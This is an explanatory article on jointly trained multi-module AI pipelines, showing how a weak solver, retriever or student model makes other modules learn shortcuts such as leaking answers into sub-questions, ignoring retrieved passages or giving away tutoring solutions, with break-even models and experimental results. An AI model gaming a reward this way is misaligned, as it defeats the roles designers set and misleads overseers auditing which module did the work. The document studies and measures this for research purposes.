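# Weak modules in jointly trained AI pipelines: how they push other modules toward shortcuts, and how to find the bottleneck

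## What is a compound AI pipeline, and how is it trained on end-to-end reward?

A compound AI pipeline handles a task through several interacting components instead of giving the whole task to one model. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) gave the usual definition, in which the components can be repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that search a collection of documents) or other external tools. A survey, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), notes that "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program" often mean much the same thing.

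Each component is called a module and has its own input and output. Modules that act earlier in the pipeline are upstream, and later ones are downstream. The designer assigns each module a role, which is its part of the task. A language model's role is usually written in its instructions, called the prompt. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which a module passes on only its finished output, such as a search query, while its prompt and intermediate reasoning stay local. An upstream module can therefore contribute to the final answer only through that output.

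Developers can train such a pipeline as a whole on a single score for its final output, called the end-to-end reward. In the simplest case, the score depends only on whether the answer is right. So when one module is too weak to do its share of the work, another can sometimes raise the score by doing that work itself or by ignoring the weak module's output.

### Three pipelines

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, paired a decomposer with a solver on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require chaining several facts. The decomposer receives the question and some supporting passages, and is prompted to write two to four simpler sub-questions. The prompt includes an example about the population of the country where Mount Everest is located. The first sub-question should ask which country that is, and the second should be "What is the population of #1?",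 where #1 stands for the solver's answer to the first. The decomposer is instructed not to write "What is the population of Nepal?", because the solver is supposed to identify the country. The solver answers the sub-questions in order and returns the final answer.

Many working systems pair a retriever with a reader, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Zaharia and colleagues reported in 2024 that, according to the software firm Databricks, 60% of language-model applications used some form of it. In Cao and colleagues' version, one language model rewrites the user's question as a search query, a term-matching retriever fetches a passage from Wikipedia, and a second language model, the reader, answers yes or no. The reader is prompted to use the passages and to say when they do not support an answer. But it also has facts from its original training stored in its weights, so it always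 has a second source of answers.

A captioner can likewise work with a reasoner that handles only text. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) describes a picture, and a separate language model uses the description to solve a maths or science problem. The roles overlap somewhat, because the vision model in the finished system also passes on a tentative solution. Its captioning, though, is trained on a score from a reasoner that receives only the caption. *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) uses a stricter prompt, which includes the question and an instruction to the vision model, in capitals, not to answer it. In *CapRL* (2025), the captioner's reward is the accuracy of a text-only model on multiple-choice questions about the image. The questions can't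 be answered without the image, so the text-only model has to find the answers in the caption.

### Why designers divide the work

The most concrete reason to use a separate reasoner is cost. Upgrading the language model inside a vision-language model normally means repeating the expensive training that ties vision to text, but a developer can swap a separate reasoner for a better one without that step. When Gou and colleagues passed the output of a 7-billion-parameter vision model to an 8-billion-parameter reasoner, with no further training, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 42.0% to 47.5%. The combined system is about twice the size of the vision model alone, so the comparison does not hold compute equal. Gou and colleagues report that their own additional training cost under $300 for each model size.

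Cao and colleagues add that a strong decomposer can plan for several cheap solvers working in parallel. This works only for sub-questions that don't depend on each other's answers. For example, a solver cannot start on "What is the population of #1?" until #1 is replaced with the answer to the first sub-question.

Retrieval can supply evidence newer than the model. As Zaharia and colleagues point out, a trained model's knowledge stops at its training data, whereas a developer can update a document collection at any time and restrict which files a given user's question may draw on. Modules can also make auditing easier. Ziems and colleagues observe that a developer can test each module in isolation, which is hard when one model does everything in a single long text. Cao and colleagues argue that decomposing a question lets a reader check the reasoning step by step through the sub-questions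 and their answers. They also argue that it allows parallel work, but their experiments include neither a timing comparison nor a trial with auditors. Both arguments are plausible, though a list of sub-questions is a useful record only if the solver really worked out the answers.

### Training on the final answer

Developers normally train a neural network by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight (an adjustable number in the model) would change the error. This requires every operation from input to output to be differentiable. Running a search engine is not differentiable, and neither is passing ordinary text from one model to another, so backpropagation can't run through a whole pipeline that includes either step. Developers can instead keep the weights fixed and tune the prompts against the final score, or they can change the weights with reinforcement learning,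 which needs only sampled outputs and a score for each.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and draws from those probabilities, so the same question can produce a different run each time. The training procedure exploits this:

1. Send one question through the whole pipeline several times.
2. Score each final answer, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
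3. Subtract the group's average score from each run's score. The difference is the run's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights so that outputs from runs with a positive advantage become more likely, and outputs from runs with a negative advantage less likely.

Cao and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, with the group's average reward as the baseline. They drew four runs per question for the decomposer pipeline and eight for the retrieval pipeline. Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used GRPO to train a single model, with 64 sampled outputs per question. GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, and it limits how much one update can change the model.

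Write r for a run's reward, m for the group's average and s for its standard deviation. The advantage is A = r − m under REINFORCE with a group baseline, and A = (r − m)/s under GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's limits on the size of the update, a run changes a module's weights in proportion to

A × ∇ log p(output | input),

where the input and output are that module's own, and ∇ log p is the direction in weight space that makes the output more probable. The second factor differs from module to module. The first, which is the only part that depends on the outcome, is the same for all of them.

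Suppose the decomposer pipeline gets the Mount Everest question four times, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The group's average reward is 0.5.

| Run | What the decomposer did | What the solver did | Reward | Advantage for both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for the country, then for the population of #1 | Got both right | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Asked the same two questions | Got the country right and the population wrong | 0 | −0.5 |
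| 3 | Asked for the mountain's height, then for the population of #1 | Gave the height correctly, then had nothing sensible to answer | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Asked only "What is the population of Nepal?" | Got it right | 1 | +0.5 |

Under GRPO, the standard deviation here is also 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1, and nothing else changes. In run 2, the decomposer did its job perfectly, but the update makes its output less likely. The update also makes the solver's correct answer about the height in run 3 less likely. In run 4, the decomposer broke its instructions but received the same reward as in run 1, where it followed them.

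Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, call this a broadcast reward, because every role receives the outcome of the whole run. In one of their workflows, three models answer a problem independently, and an aggregator then produces the final answer. A model that answered wrongly still gets a positive signal whenever the aggregator is right. The multi-module version of GRPO from Ziems and colleagues groups matching calls across runs, such as the second call to the query writer in each run, but it still gives every call the reward of the entire program.

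Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each module contributed to a shared reward. It also arises within a single model, because basic GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, including the tokens in wasted steps. Repetition partly solves the problem. Over thousands of questions, sensible sub-questions precede correct answers more often than silly ones do, and bad luck like that in run 2 averages out. Zeng and colleagues trained 36 combinations of workflow, model size, task and weight-sharing scheme, once each, and every one became more accurate than the untrained workflow.

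Repetition cannot separate run 1 from run 4. If the two styles of decomposition lead to correct answers equally often, the reward reinforces them equally. If naming Nepal leads to correct answers more often, the reward reinforces it more, and more data only strengthens that effect.

The size of the signal also depends on how rare success is. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the successful run has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed run has −0.25, so a lone success is reinforced more strongly than each of two successes would be. When every run in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the pipeline learns nothing from that question. *RePO* (2025) describes this known drawback of GRPO for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

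### Which weights the reward changes

End-to-end training doesn't have to update every module. Some modules can be frozen, meaning their weights stay fixed while others learn. Cao and colleagues froze the retriever in their retrieval pipeline and trained the language models around it through separate adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged model. Gou and colleagues trained their vision model to write captions for a frozen reasoner. The reasoner attempts the problem from each caption, and the vision model's reward depends on whether the reasoner succeeds. According to Zeng and colleagues, the developers of the model Kimi K2.5 froze its sub-agents to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training.

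Freezing all but one module simplifies the credit problem, since only one module can change. But if the weak module is frozen, it can't improve, so any rise in the reward has to come from the rest of the pipeline working around it. Training every module gives the weak one a chance to improve, though a very small model may have little room to do so.

A single set of weights can also play several roles, distinguished only by the prompt. Ziems and colleagues ran their experiments this way, and Zeng and colleagues ran each workflow both with one policy for all roles and with one adapter per type of role. When roles share weights, an update from one role changes behaviour in all of them. Sharing weights rules out the most obvious imbalance, a large model paired with a small one, but one role may still be harder than another or have less information.

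### Capability mismatch

Cao and colleagues use a decomposer with 7 billion parameters and a solver with half a billion. They chose this gap because practitioners often have a strong model plan and a small one execute, and because a weak solver makes it easy for the decomposer to take over the solver's work. This is a capability mismatch, in which a module is too weak for its role while another module in the same pipeline could do that work.

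Both parts of the definition matter. A captioner that misreads diagrams is weak, but a text-only reasoner can't take over its job because it can't see the picture. The reasoner can at best guess from the wording of the question, and the pipeline will mostly be wrong. If the reasoner is the weak module, there is a mismatch, because the vision model has the picture and, in designs that also show it the question, can attempt the whole problem.

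Every real module makes mistakes, and mistakes alone are not a mismatch. A solver that correctly answers nine out of ten well-formed sub-questions is imperfect, but a decomposer that asks good questions will usually get correct answers from it. A solver is too weak for the role if it fails most sub-questions however well the decomposer phrases them. There is no agreed threshold between the two, and where a module falls depends on the questions as much as on the model. A half-billion-parameter solver may be able to look up one fact in a passage but fail when it has to compare two. The retrieval pipeline is a borderline case. Its retriever sometimes returns the wrong passage, but the reader can often answer from memory, so whether the retriever is imperfect or too weak depends on how often its passages mislead the reader.

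In a pipeline, a shortcut is behaviour that raises the end-to-end reward by departing from the module's role. Cao and colleagues class it as reward hacking, which means exploiting a gap between the score and what the designer wanted. Gou and colleagues used the same term when their captioner began solving problems instead of describing images. Here, though, the final answer can be correct and the checker sound, because the gap lies in which module did the work. Shortcut learning, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues described it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), is different because the model picks up a spurious cue in its data, such as the grass around a cow, and fails when the cow is on a beach. A decomposer that writes "Nepal" needs no spurious cue, since Nepal is the right country.

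## When does a weak module make a shortcut pay better than the assigned job?

Writing "Nepal" into a sub-question is answer leakage, a shortcut in which an upstream module puts all or part of the answer into its message. Whether training favours leaking the answer or asking for the country depends on how often each leads to a correct final answer. A weak solver often fails on good sub-questions, so a decomposer can get more reward by leaking answers even if many of them are wrong.

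### The break-even point

A small model makes the comparison exact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are made up.

On the honest route, the decomposer writes a good set of n sub-questions with probability g, and the solver answers each one correctly with probability q. If the solver's successes are independent of one another, the pipeline gets the final answer right with probability

g × qⁿ.

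On the leaking route, the decomposer works out the final answer with probability a and writes it into a sub-question. The solver then copies it out correctly with probability c, so the pipeline is right with probability

a × c.

Suppose g = 0.9, q = 0.5, n = 2, a = 0.6 and c = 0.95. Honest decomposition succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.225, and leaking succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. These are also the average rewards, since the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Leaking therefore gets about two and a half times the average reward of honest decomposition, even though the decomposer gets the answer wrong four times in ten.

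Leaking pays better whenever a × c is greater than g × qⁿ. Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the solver accuracy at which the routes break even:

q* = (a × c / g)^(1/n).

| Number of sub-questions | Honest reward if q = 0.5 | Honest reward if q = 0.9 | Reward for leaking | Break-even accuracy q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
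| 3 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

Errors compound when the modules do their assigned jobs, because each sub-question is another chance to fail. In this example, a solver that gets nine out of ten sub-questions right is accurate enough for the assigned job to score better than the shortcut with four steps, but not with five.

The table keeps a at 0.6 however long the chain is, which favors leaking, since longer questions are usually harder for the decomposer too. If the decomposer must instead get every step right itself, each with probability b, then a = bⁿ and the break-even accuracy becomes b × (c/g)^(1/n). With b = 0.775, which gives a = 0.6 for two steps, q* is about 0.80 for two steps and 0.79 for four, so the length of the chain now hardly matters. Leaking pays better unless the solver is at least about as good as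 the decomposer at a single step, which it usually isn't in a pipeline that pairs a large planner with a small solver.

With q = 0.5 and two steps, leaking the answer works better than the assigned job even for a decomposer that is usually wrong, as long as it finds the answer in at least 24% of cases (0.225/0.95).

### What leaking requires

Leaking is possible only if the strong module can do the weak module's work, sees the information that work requires, and can send a message that carries the result. If it lacks the ability or the information, *a* drops to the level of a guess, and if it can't send such a message, *c* drops to that level.

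Cao and colleagues' decomposer meets all three conditions. It is much larger than the solver, receives the supporting passages and writes free text. The query writer in their retrieval pipeline may well be able to answer a yes/no question, but it can't simply write "yes" to the reader. Its output goes to a search program, and the reader receives only the original question and the retrieved passage, so the query writer can only influence which passage that is.

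A module can still take a shortcut when its message is narrow, though. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) shows this for selective rationalization, a method for making text classifiers easier to interpret. One network, the generator, selects a few words from a text, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words are meant to explain the classification. The generator can't add words, but it could still pass on the label by selecting the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor would only need to detect which position the word came from. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer wrote that a beer "looks pretty gross", and a generator with a built-in guess at the label selected ". looks" and two instances of "no".

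According to the same paper, any cooperative system of this kind is vulnerable to the problem if the generator has enough capacity and can guess the label accurately. The receiving module has to learn a private code like this, so the code has little chance to develop if the designer freezes that module. The generator could still pass along the answer in plain English, which needs no code.

A module's message can give away the answer even when nobody thinks of the message as an answer. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained a retriever together with a language model that fills in missing words. If the retriever returned the document that a sentence came from, the language model could copy the missing word from it. Guu and colleagues excluded that document during training, because otherwise the retriever ends up looking for exact matches and learns little about other kinds of relevance.

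A tutoring experiment shows how much leakage can occur when all three conditions hold and the weak module often fails. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor to help a fixed student model with maths problems. They chose problems that the student solved on its own between 1% and 60% of the time. The student has 8 billion parameters, so it is weak here because of the problems, not its size. The tutor can attempt each problem itself and talks to the student in ordinary text.

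In one training run by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the tutor's score depended only on its formatting and on whether the student could solve the problem after the conversation. That tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations about new problems, compared with 29.3% for the untrained model. Leakage fell sharply when the researchers penalised it. They used only one student model, so the result can't show how much of the leakage was due to the student's weakness. A tutor might give answers even to a student who hardly needed them, if that still raised the score a little.

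### When the weak module comes first

The weak module can also be upstream of the one that takes the shortcut. In a retrieval pipeline, the reader produces the final answer, so it can get around a poor retriever by answering from memory, without sending anything to another module.

Consider yes/no questions. Let r be the share of questions for which the retriever finds a good passage, and e the reader's accuracy when it follows a good passage. Suppose that following a bad passage is no better than tossing a coin. A reader that always follows the passage is then right with probability

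r × e + (1 − r)/2.

With r = 0.6 and e = 0.9, this is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. If the reader can answer correctly from memory more than 74% of the time, it is more accurate when it ignores the passages. The threshold is lower if the bad passages are misleading. For example, it falls to 66% if the reader is right only 30% of the time when it follows one.

This comparison assumes that the reader can't distinguish good passages from bad ones. If it could, it would follow the good passages and answer from memory otherwise. With a memory that is right 75% of the time, it would score 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.84, which is higher than if it always followed the passage or always ignored it. So the incentive to ignore retrieval altogether comes partly from the retriever's mistakes and partly from the reader's inability to spot them.

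The instruction to say when the passages don't support an answer can further favor the shortcut, because the reward in Cao and colleagues' pipeline counts a refusal as wrong. In the example above, a reader that always followed the instruction would refuse on every bad passage and score only r × e = 0.54. A reader that answered from memory instead would score higher if its memory were right more than 54% of the time.

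Cao and colleagues explain their reader's drift in much the same way, arguing that relying on memory is often safer because the retriever is sometimes wrong. But they used a single frozen retriever, so their experiment can't show whether better retrieval would have reduced the drift. An earlier paper, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), did vary the retriever's quality during training, though it trained its readers with correct answers rather than with reinforcement learning. It then tested them on passages with the original answer swapped for a different one. Readers trained on less relevant passages tended to give the original answer anyway, in effect ignoring the passage. Larger readers did this more, which makes sense if they remember more facts.

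*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a reader that received many passages at once during training rarely fell back on memorised answers, in less than 3.6% of cases on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. It relied on memory more when the retrieved passages contained the right answer less often. Together, the two papers support the role of r in the model, though neither tested where the threshold lies.

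### Why the change can be sudden

Even when leaking earns more reward, a decomposer that mostly follows its instructions will rarely leak at first. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour the model produces, so the shift toward leaking starts slowly.

Suppose a number z, called a logit, controls how often the decomposer leaks. The leaking share is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so p is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to 1 when z is large. Δ is the reward for leaking minus the reward for honest decomposition, which is 0.57 − 0.225 = 0.345 in the first example. The average reward there is 0.225 + pΔ.

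A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Training moves z in proportion to its effect on the average reward, which is p(1 − p)Δ. The resulting change in p picks up the factor p(1 − p) a second time, so p grows at a rate proportional to

[p(1 − p)]² × Δ.

The squared term is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 but about 0.0004 at p = 0.02, so leaking spreads roughly 160 times more slowly at p = 0.02. As the share grows from 2% to 50%, about three quarters of the training time passes before it reaches 10%.

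*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same term for a simple problem with two situations and two possible actions, along with another term for interference between the situations. The paper attributes the slow start to a reinforcement learner generating its own training data. If a teacher showed the model the rewarded action every time, p would grow in proportion to p(1 − p)² instead, and growth at 2% would be only six or seven times slower than at 50%.

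Sampling in groups leads to the same conclusion. If all four runs for a question are honest, training compares only honest runs with each other, and their pushes on z cancel out. A group can move z only if it contains both honest and shortcut runs, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p⁴.

| Share of runs that leak | Groups of four with both kinds of run | Growth compared with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
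| 2% | 8% | about 160 times slower |
| 5% | 19% | about 28 times slower |
| 14% | 45% | about 4 times slower |
| 50% | 88% | the same |

Even a group that mixes leaking and honest runs can discourage leaking, though such groups encourage it on average. With one leaking run, three honest ones, and the success rates from the first example, the leaking run is the only success in about 27% of groups and gets a large positive advantage. In about 23%, the leaking run fails and at least one honest run succeeds, so training discourages leaking. While mixed groups are rare, when leaking takes off therefore depends heavily on chance. Bigger groups would contain a leaking run more often and make the timing less erratic, but leaking wouldn't grow much faster on average, because each leaking run would be a smaller part of its group.

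The solver's weakness affects how fast training moves toward leaking, as well as whether it does. If q were 0.75 instead of 0.5, honest decomposition would earn about 0.51, and leaking's advantage would shrink from 0.345 to 0.06. Training would still end in leaking, but it would take more than five times as long to get there.

The formula can't fully explain the most striking real case, Cao and colleagues' experiment. After four epochs of training, leakage tripled within a single epoch (one pass through the training questions). But about 14% of the decomposer's sub-questions already contained the answer before training. If a similar share of runs leaked, growth at the start of training should have been only about four times slower than its maximum, which would produce a steady climb rather than a long wait followed by a jump.

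One likely reason is that a real decomposer uses the same weights for every question, rather than a separate logit for each, so learning to leak on one question makes leaking more likely on others. Cao and colleagues compared the decomposer's weight changes from one epoch to the next and found that their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) rose from 0.23 to a peak of 0.55 around epoch 4 or 5. They argue that this alignment came first and drove the leakage. But the peak coincided with the jump, so the timing alone doesn't show which caused the other. The gap may also have widened during training, for example if the decomposer got better at finding answers.

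### Why the shortcut can lock in

If the solver is also in training and the decomposer leaks the answer into most sub-questions, the solver earns its reward by copying, so training raises c and does little for q. Meanwhile, the decomposer may get better at finding answers. If a rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and c rises to 1, the break-even accuracy for two steps rises from 0.80 to 0.94. The solver would then have to improve more to make honest decomposition worthwhile, while getting hardly any practice at solving.

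The same growth formula applies when 98% of runs leak. Honest runs are then as rare as leaks were at 2%, so they would recover as slowly as leaks first spread, even if honest runs started to earn more reward.

In the model, a lot depends on whether the solver improves enough before leaking becomes common. While leaking is rare, the solver still gets mostly genuine sub-questions. If its accuracy passes 0.80 during that time, the reward gap changes sign and training starts to suppress leaking. A frozen solver can't improve to that level, and a very small one may not either.

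If the decomposer learns to leak answers before the solver learns to solve, the pipeline can also end up less accurate. Suppose practice could bring the solver to q = 0.85. With honest sub-questions, the pipeline would then be right with probability 0.9 × 0.85² = 0.65, compared with 0.57 from leaking. But once leaking is established, neither module can raise its reward by changing alone. If the decomposer went back to honest sub-questions while q was still 0.5, its reward would drop to 0.225. If the solver learned to solve while every sub-question still contained the answer, its reward would stay the same.

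Researchers ran into versions of this trap in earlier two-part systems, and *REALM* is the clearest case for retrieval. Its retriever gives each document a probability, and its language model predicts a missing word from the sentence and a document, so that backpropagation can run through both parts. According to Guu and colleagues, a retriever that starts out untrained returns unrelated documents, and the language model learns to ignore them. The retriever then gets no useful signal and can't improve, so using its documents still wouldn't help the language model's predictions.

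Their formula for the retriever's update shows why the signal disappears. Let x be the sentence, y the missing word and z now a document. Training changes the document's relevance score in proportion to

r(z) = [p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] × p(z | x).

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the retriever gives the document, p(y | z, x) is the probability of the right word given that document, and p(y | x) is the average over all documents. A document's score goes up if it makes the right word more likely than average. If the language model ignores the documents, the right word is equally likely with every document, so the ratio is 1 and r(z) is 0 for all of them, however good or bad they are. Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the retriever on a simple task of its own.

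The retriever in this example is large enough for its job but hasn't learned it yet, and joint training can keep it from ever doing so. A weak module can therefore result from joint training as well as cause shortcuts.

The other precedent comes from selective rationalization, where Yu and colleagues (2021) call the problem interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Suppose a text has two sentences and the first is more informative. If the generator starts by selecting the second sentence, the predictor learns to classify from that one. Switching to the first would then raise the error, because the predictor hasn't learned to use it. So the generator keeps selecting the second sentence, and the predictor gets even more practice on it.

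They illustrate this with a table of payoffs, in which higher is better:

| | Predictor has learned sentence 1 | Predictor has learned sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is −1, but a pair that has settled on −2 is in a Nash equilibrium and will stay there. The generator would get −10 if it switched alone, and the predictor would get −20.

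Yu and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the predictor always adapts fully to the generator's selections, the error is a concave function of the generator's selection probabilities, so its graph is shaped like an arch. The arch is lowest at its ends, where the generator always picks the same sentence. Training can get stuck at either end, including the one with the higher error.

Yu and colleagues tested this on beer reviews, where the task was to predict the reviewer's opinion of a single aspect, such as aroma. The first sentence of a review is usually about the beer's appearance, and it contained the right evidence on aroma in only 0.5% of the test reviews. They trained the predictor on first sentences alone before training it together with the generator. After 10 epochs of this pretraining, the generator later selected the first sentence in 14.5% of reviews. After 20 epochs,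 it did so in 80.5%. The match between its selections and the evidence marked by human annotators fell from an F1 score of 61.5 to 11.0 out of 100, while classification accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 76.8%.

Only a badly skewed start produced a failure this severe. On the ordinary version of the aroma task, the same method scored 65.9 for matching the human evidence. Yu and colleagues found that it selected the wrong kind of sentence for more than 20% of reviews in the first few epochs but largely recovered. They proposed a remedy, but *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) notes that it doesn't guarantee that the two parts will avoid the trap.

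### What the model leaves out

The break-even formula can mislead because it uses averages. An average accuracy of q = 0.5 could mean that the solver has an even chance on every sub-question, or that it gets every sub-question right on half of the questions and every one wrong on the other half. In the second case, honest decomposition with two steps earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, twice what the formula gives. A decomposer could also learn to leak only on the questions where the solver fails, so there may be no single threshold at which the whole pipeline switches to the shortcut.

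The decomposer and solver also tend to do well on the same questions. If the decomposer can answer mostly easy questions that the solver can handle too, leaking adds less than you would expect from the overall values of a and q. Developers applying the model should estimate these values separately for easy and hard questions.

The model also simplifies training by leaving out GRPO's rescaling and its limits on each update, both of which would change how quickly leaking takes over. It also leaves out lucky guesses on the honest route, which are common on yes/no questions and would make leaking less attractive.

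The model's most important omission is probably partial leakage. The model includes only two options, but a decomposer can also fill in one step and leave the rest to the solver. Cao and colleagues give an example in which the question asks for another county that borders the county where Imperial is located. Their decomposer correctly asked first where Imperial, Texas, is, but then wrote "Pecos County, Texas" into the remaining sub-questions instead of using #1. The solver no longer had to get the first step right, but it still had to find the neighbouring county (Crockett County). The tutors that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with little or no penalty for leaking similarly gave away fragments of the solution, such as "2+3=?".

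Partial leaks also raise the reward. If the decomposer fills in the first step and gets it right 80% of the time, and the solver still has an even chance on the second, the pipeline is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. That is more than the 0.225 for honest decomposition and less than the 0.57 for giving away the whole answer. A decomposer that never leaks the full answer at first can therefore learn to do so gradually, because each further step it fills in raises the reward.

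## What have experiments with a weak module shown?

In Cao and colleagues' decomposer pipeline, the solver is far weaker than the decomposer. After training on the final answer alone, the pipeline was more than twice as accurate, and most of the decomposer's sub-questions contained answers. So this leakage can grow a great deal when the solver is weak. It is hard to say how much of that growth the solver's weakness caused, because Cao and colleagues never tried a stronger solver.

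### A decomposer with a weak solver

The 7-billion-parameter decomposer and the half-billion-parameter solver are both Qwen2.5 models. Cao and colleagues trained the pipeline three times with different random seeds, for ten epochs each, and tested it on 200 MuSiQue questions. They also did three runs with a constraint called Role Anchor, which penalises the decomposer if its role instructions stop influencing its wording as they did before training. The table shows averages over three runs.

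| | Before training | Trained on the final answer | Trained with the constraint added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.240 | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Share of sub-questions containing a gold entity | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy with the passages removed | not reported | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A gold entity is a name from the dataset's correct answers. The share rose by a factor of two to five with every seed. This increase includes the sudden jump after epoch 4 described earlier.

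Without the passages (last row), the pipeline got almost everything wrong, so the decomposer must have been taking the answers from the passages, not recalling them from its original training.

The figure of 0.60 doesn't mean that the decomposer revealed the final answer to 60% of the questions. Cao and colleagues define the measure in terms of the gold answer, but in the Imperial example they also count sub-questions that mention Pecos County, which answers only the first step. The measure can also count one intermediate name several times, because a decomposer that answers the first step may repeat the name in each later sub-question. The decomposer clearly did much more of the solving after training, but a lot of the increase may come from partial leaks, which still leave some of the solving to the solver.

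Instructions alone didn't prevent leakage, even before training. In a separate check, 13% of the untrained decomposer's sub-questions contained a gold entity when the prompt warned against it, compared with 21% under a plainer prompt without the warning.

### How much of the gain came from leaking?

Cao and colleagues tested a constraint that held the decomposer to its role. Training raised accuracy by an average of 0.310 without the constraint and 0.057 with it. They report that the constraint removed 86% ± 19% of the gain, slightly more than the 82% implied by the average gains (1 − 0.057/0.310).

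Both figures can be correct. Cao and colleagues give theirs as a result "across seeds", which suggests that they worked out a percentage for each seed and then averaged the three. That method gives a run with a small gain as much weight as a run with a large one. These made-up numbers have the same average gains as the real experiment:

| Seed | Gain without the constraint | Gain with the constraint | Share of the gain lost |
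|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 65% |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.057 | 85% |

The shares in the last column average 85%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, but the loss calculated from the average gains is 82%.

The uncertainty matters more than the difference between 82% and 86%. Cao and colleagues don't say what the ±19% represents. If it is the standard deviation over three runs, a 95% confidence interval would stretch from about 39% to well over 100%. A loss of more than 100% would mean that the constrained pipeline ended up less accurate than it was before training. The gain of 0.057 is also only about 11 of the 200 test questions. When they compared different strengths of the constraint, the strength used for the main result gave an accuracy of 0.35 instead of 0.297, which would be a loss of about 65% of the same unconstrained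 gain.

Even a more precise version of the 86% figure would measure how much accuracy the pipeline loses under the constraint, which may not be how much it gained by leaking answers. The constraint penalises any change in how the role instructions affect the decomposer's wording, whether or not it leaks an answer. It might therefore also stop the decomposer from learning to write sub-questions that are easier for a small solver. In that case, some of the missing 0.253 would be legitimate learning that the constraint blocked.

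Cao and colleagues argue that the constraint mainly blocks leaking. They averaged the unconstrained decomposer's weight changes over epochs 4 to 6, when leakage was growing fastest, and called the result the drift direction. The unconstrained decomposer's changes scored +0.50 on their measure of alignment with that direction, and the constrained decomposer's scored −0.06. But the average also includes anything else the decomposer learned during those epochs, so the test can't separate leaking from better decomposition.

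The constrained decomposer's changes also had little in common from one epoch to the next, with a cosine similarity of about 0.07, compared with 0.36 without the constraint. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that there was little left to learn once the constraint prevented leaking. That may be right, but a constraint that held back useful learning could produce the same pattern.

It is also unclear how much the solver's weakness contributed to the leakage. Cao and colleagues argue that the decomposer had little room for honest improvement because its solver was so weak, which fits the break-even model. But even with a 7-billion-parameter solver, the decomposer might have leaked answers if doing so raised the reward slightly. Researchers could test this by training the same decomposer with solvers of several sizes. If the solver's weakness causes the leakage, the decomposer should leak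 less as the solver gets larger.

It is also unclear whether the solver could improve during training. The modules had independent adapters, which suggests that Cao and colleagues trained both, but they don't say so outright. If the solver was frozen, the results don't show whether a weak solver can learn its job before leaking becomes dominant.

### A reader with an unreliable retriever

The constraint hurt performance much less in Cao and colleagues' retrieval pipeline, which answers yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. They suggest this is because the reader had more to learn legitimately than the decomposer did. But the two pipelines also differ in their task, model sizes, initial training and strength of constraint, so we can't tell from the comparison what a weak solver contributes.

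The query writer and the reader each have 3 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues first gave the pipeline three epochs of supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with three seeds and tested it on 176 questions.

To check whether the reader was using the passages, one test replaced them with passages that supported the opposite answer. For example, the answer to "Are Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo in the same state?" is yes, because the original passages place both in California. The altered passages place Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that follows them should answer no. In another test, the reader received an unrelated passage and should have declined to answer. Declining counts as wrong, so a lower score is better on this test.

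| | Untrained model | Start of reinforcement learning | Trained on the final answer | Trained with the constraint added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with retrieved passages | not reported | not reported | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Accuracy with swapped passages | 0.659 | 0.86 | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Accuracy with unrelated passages | 0.205 | not reported | 0.187 | 0.030 |

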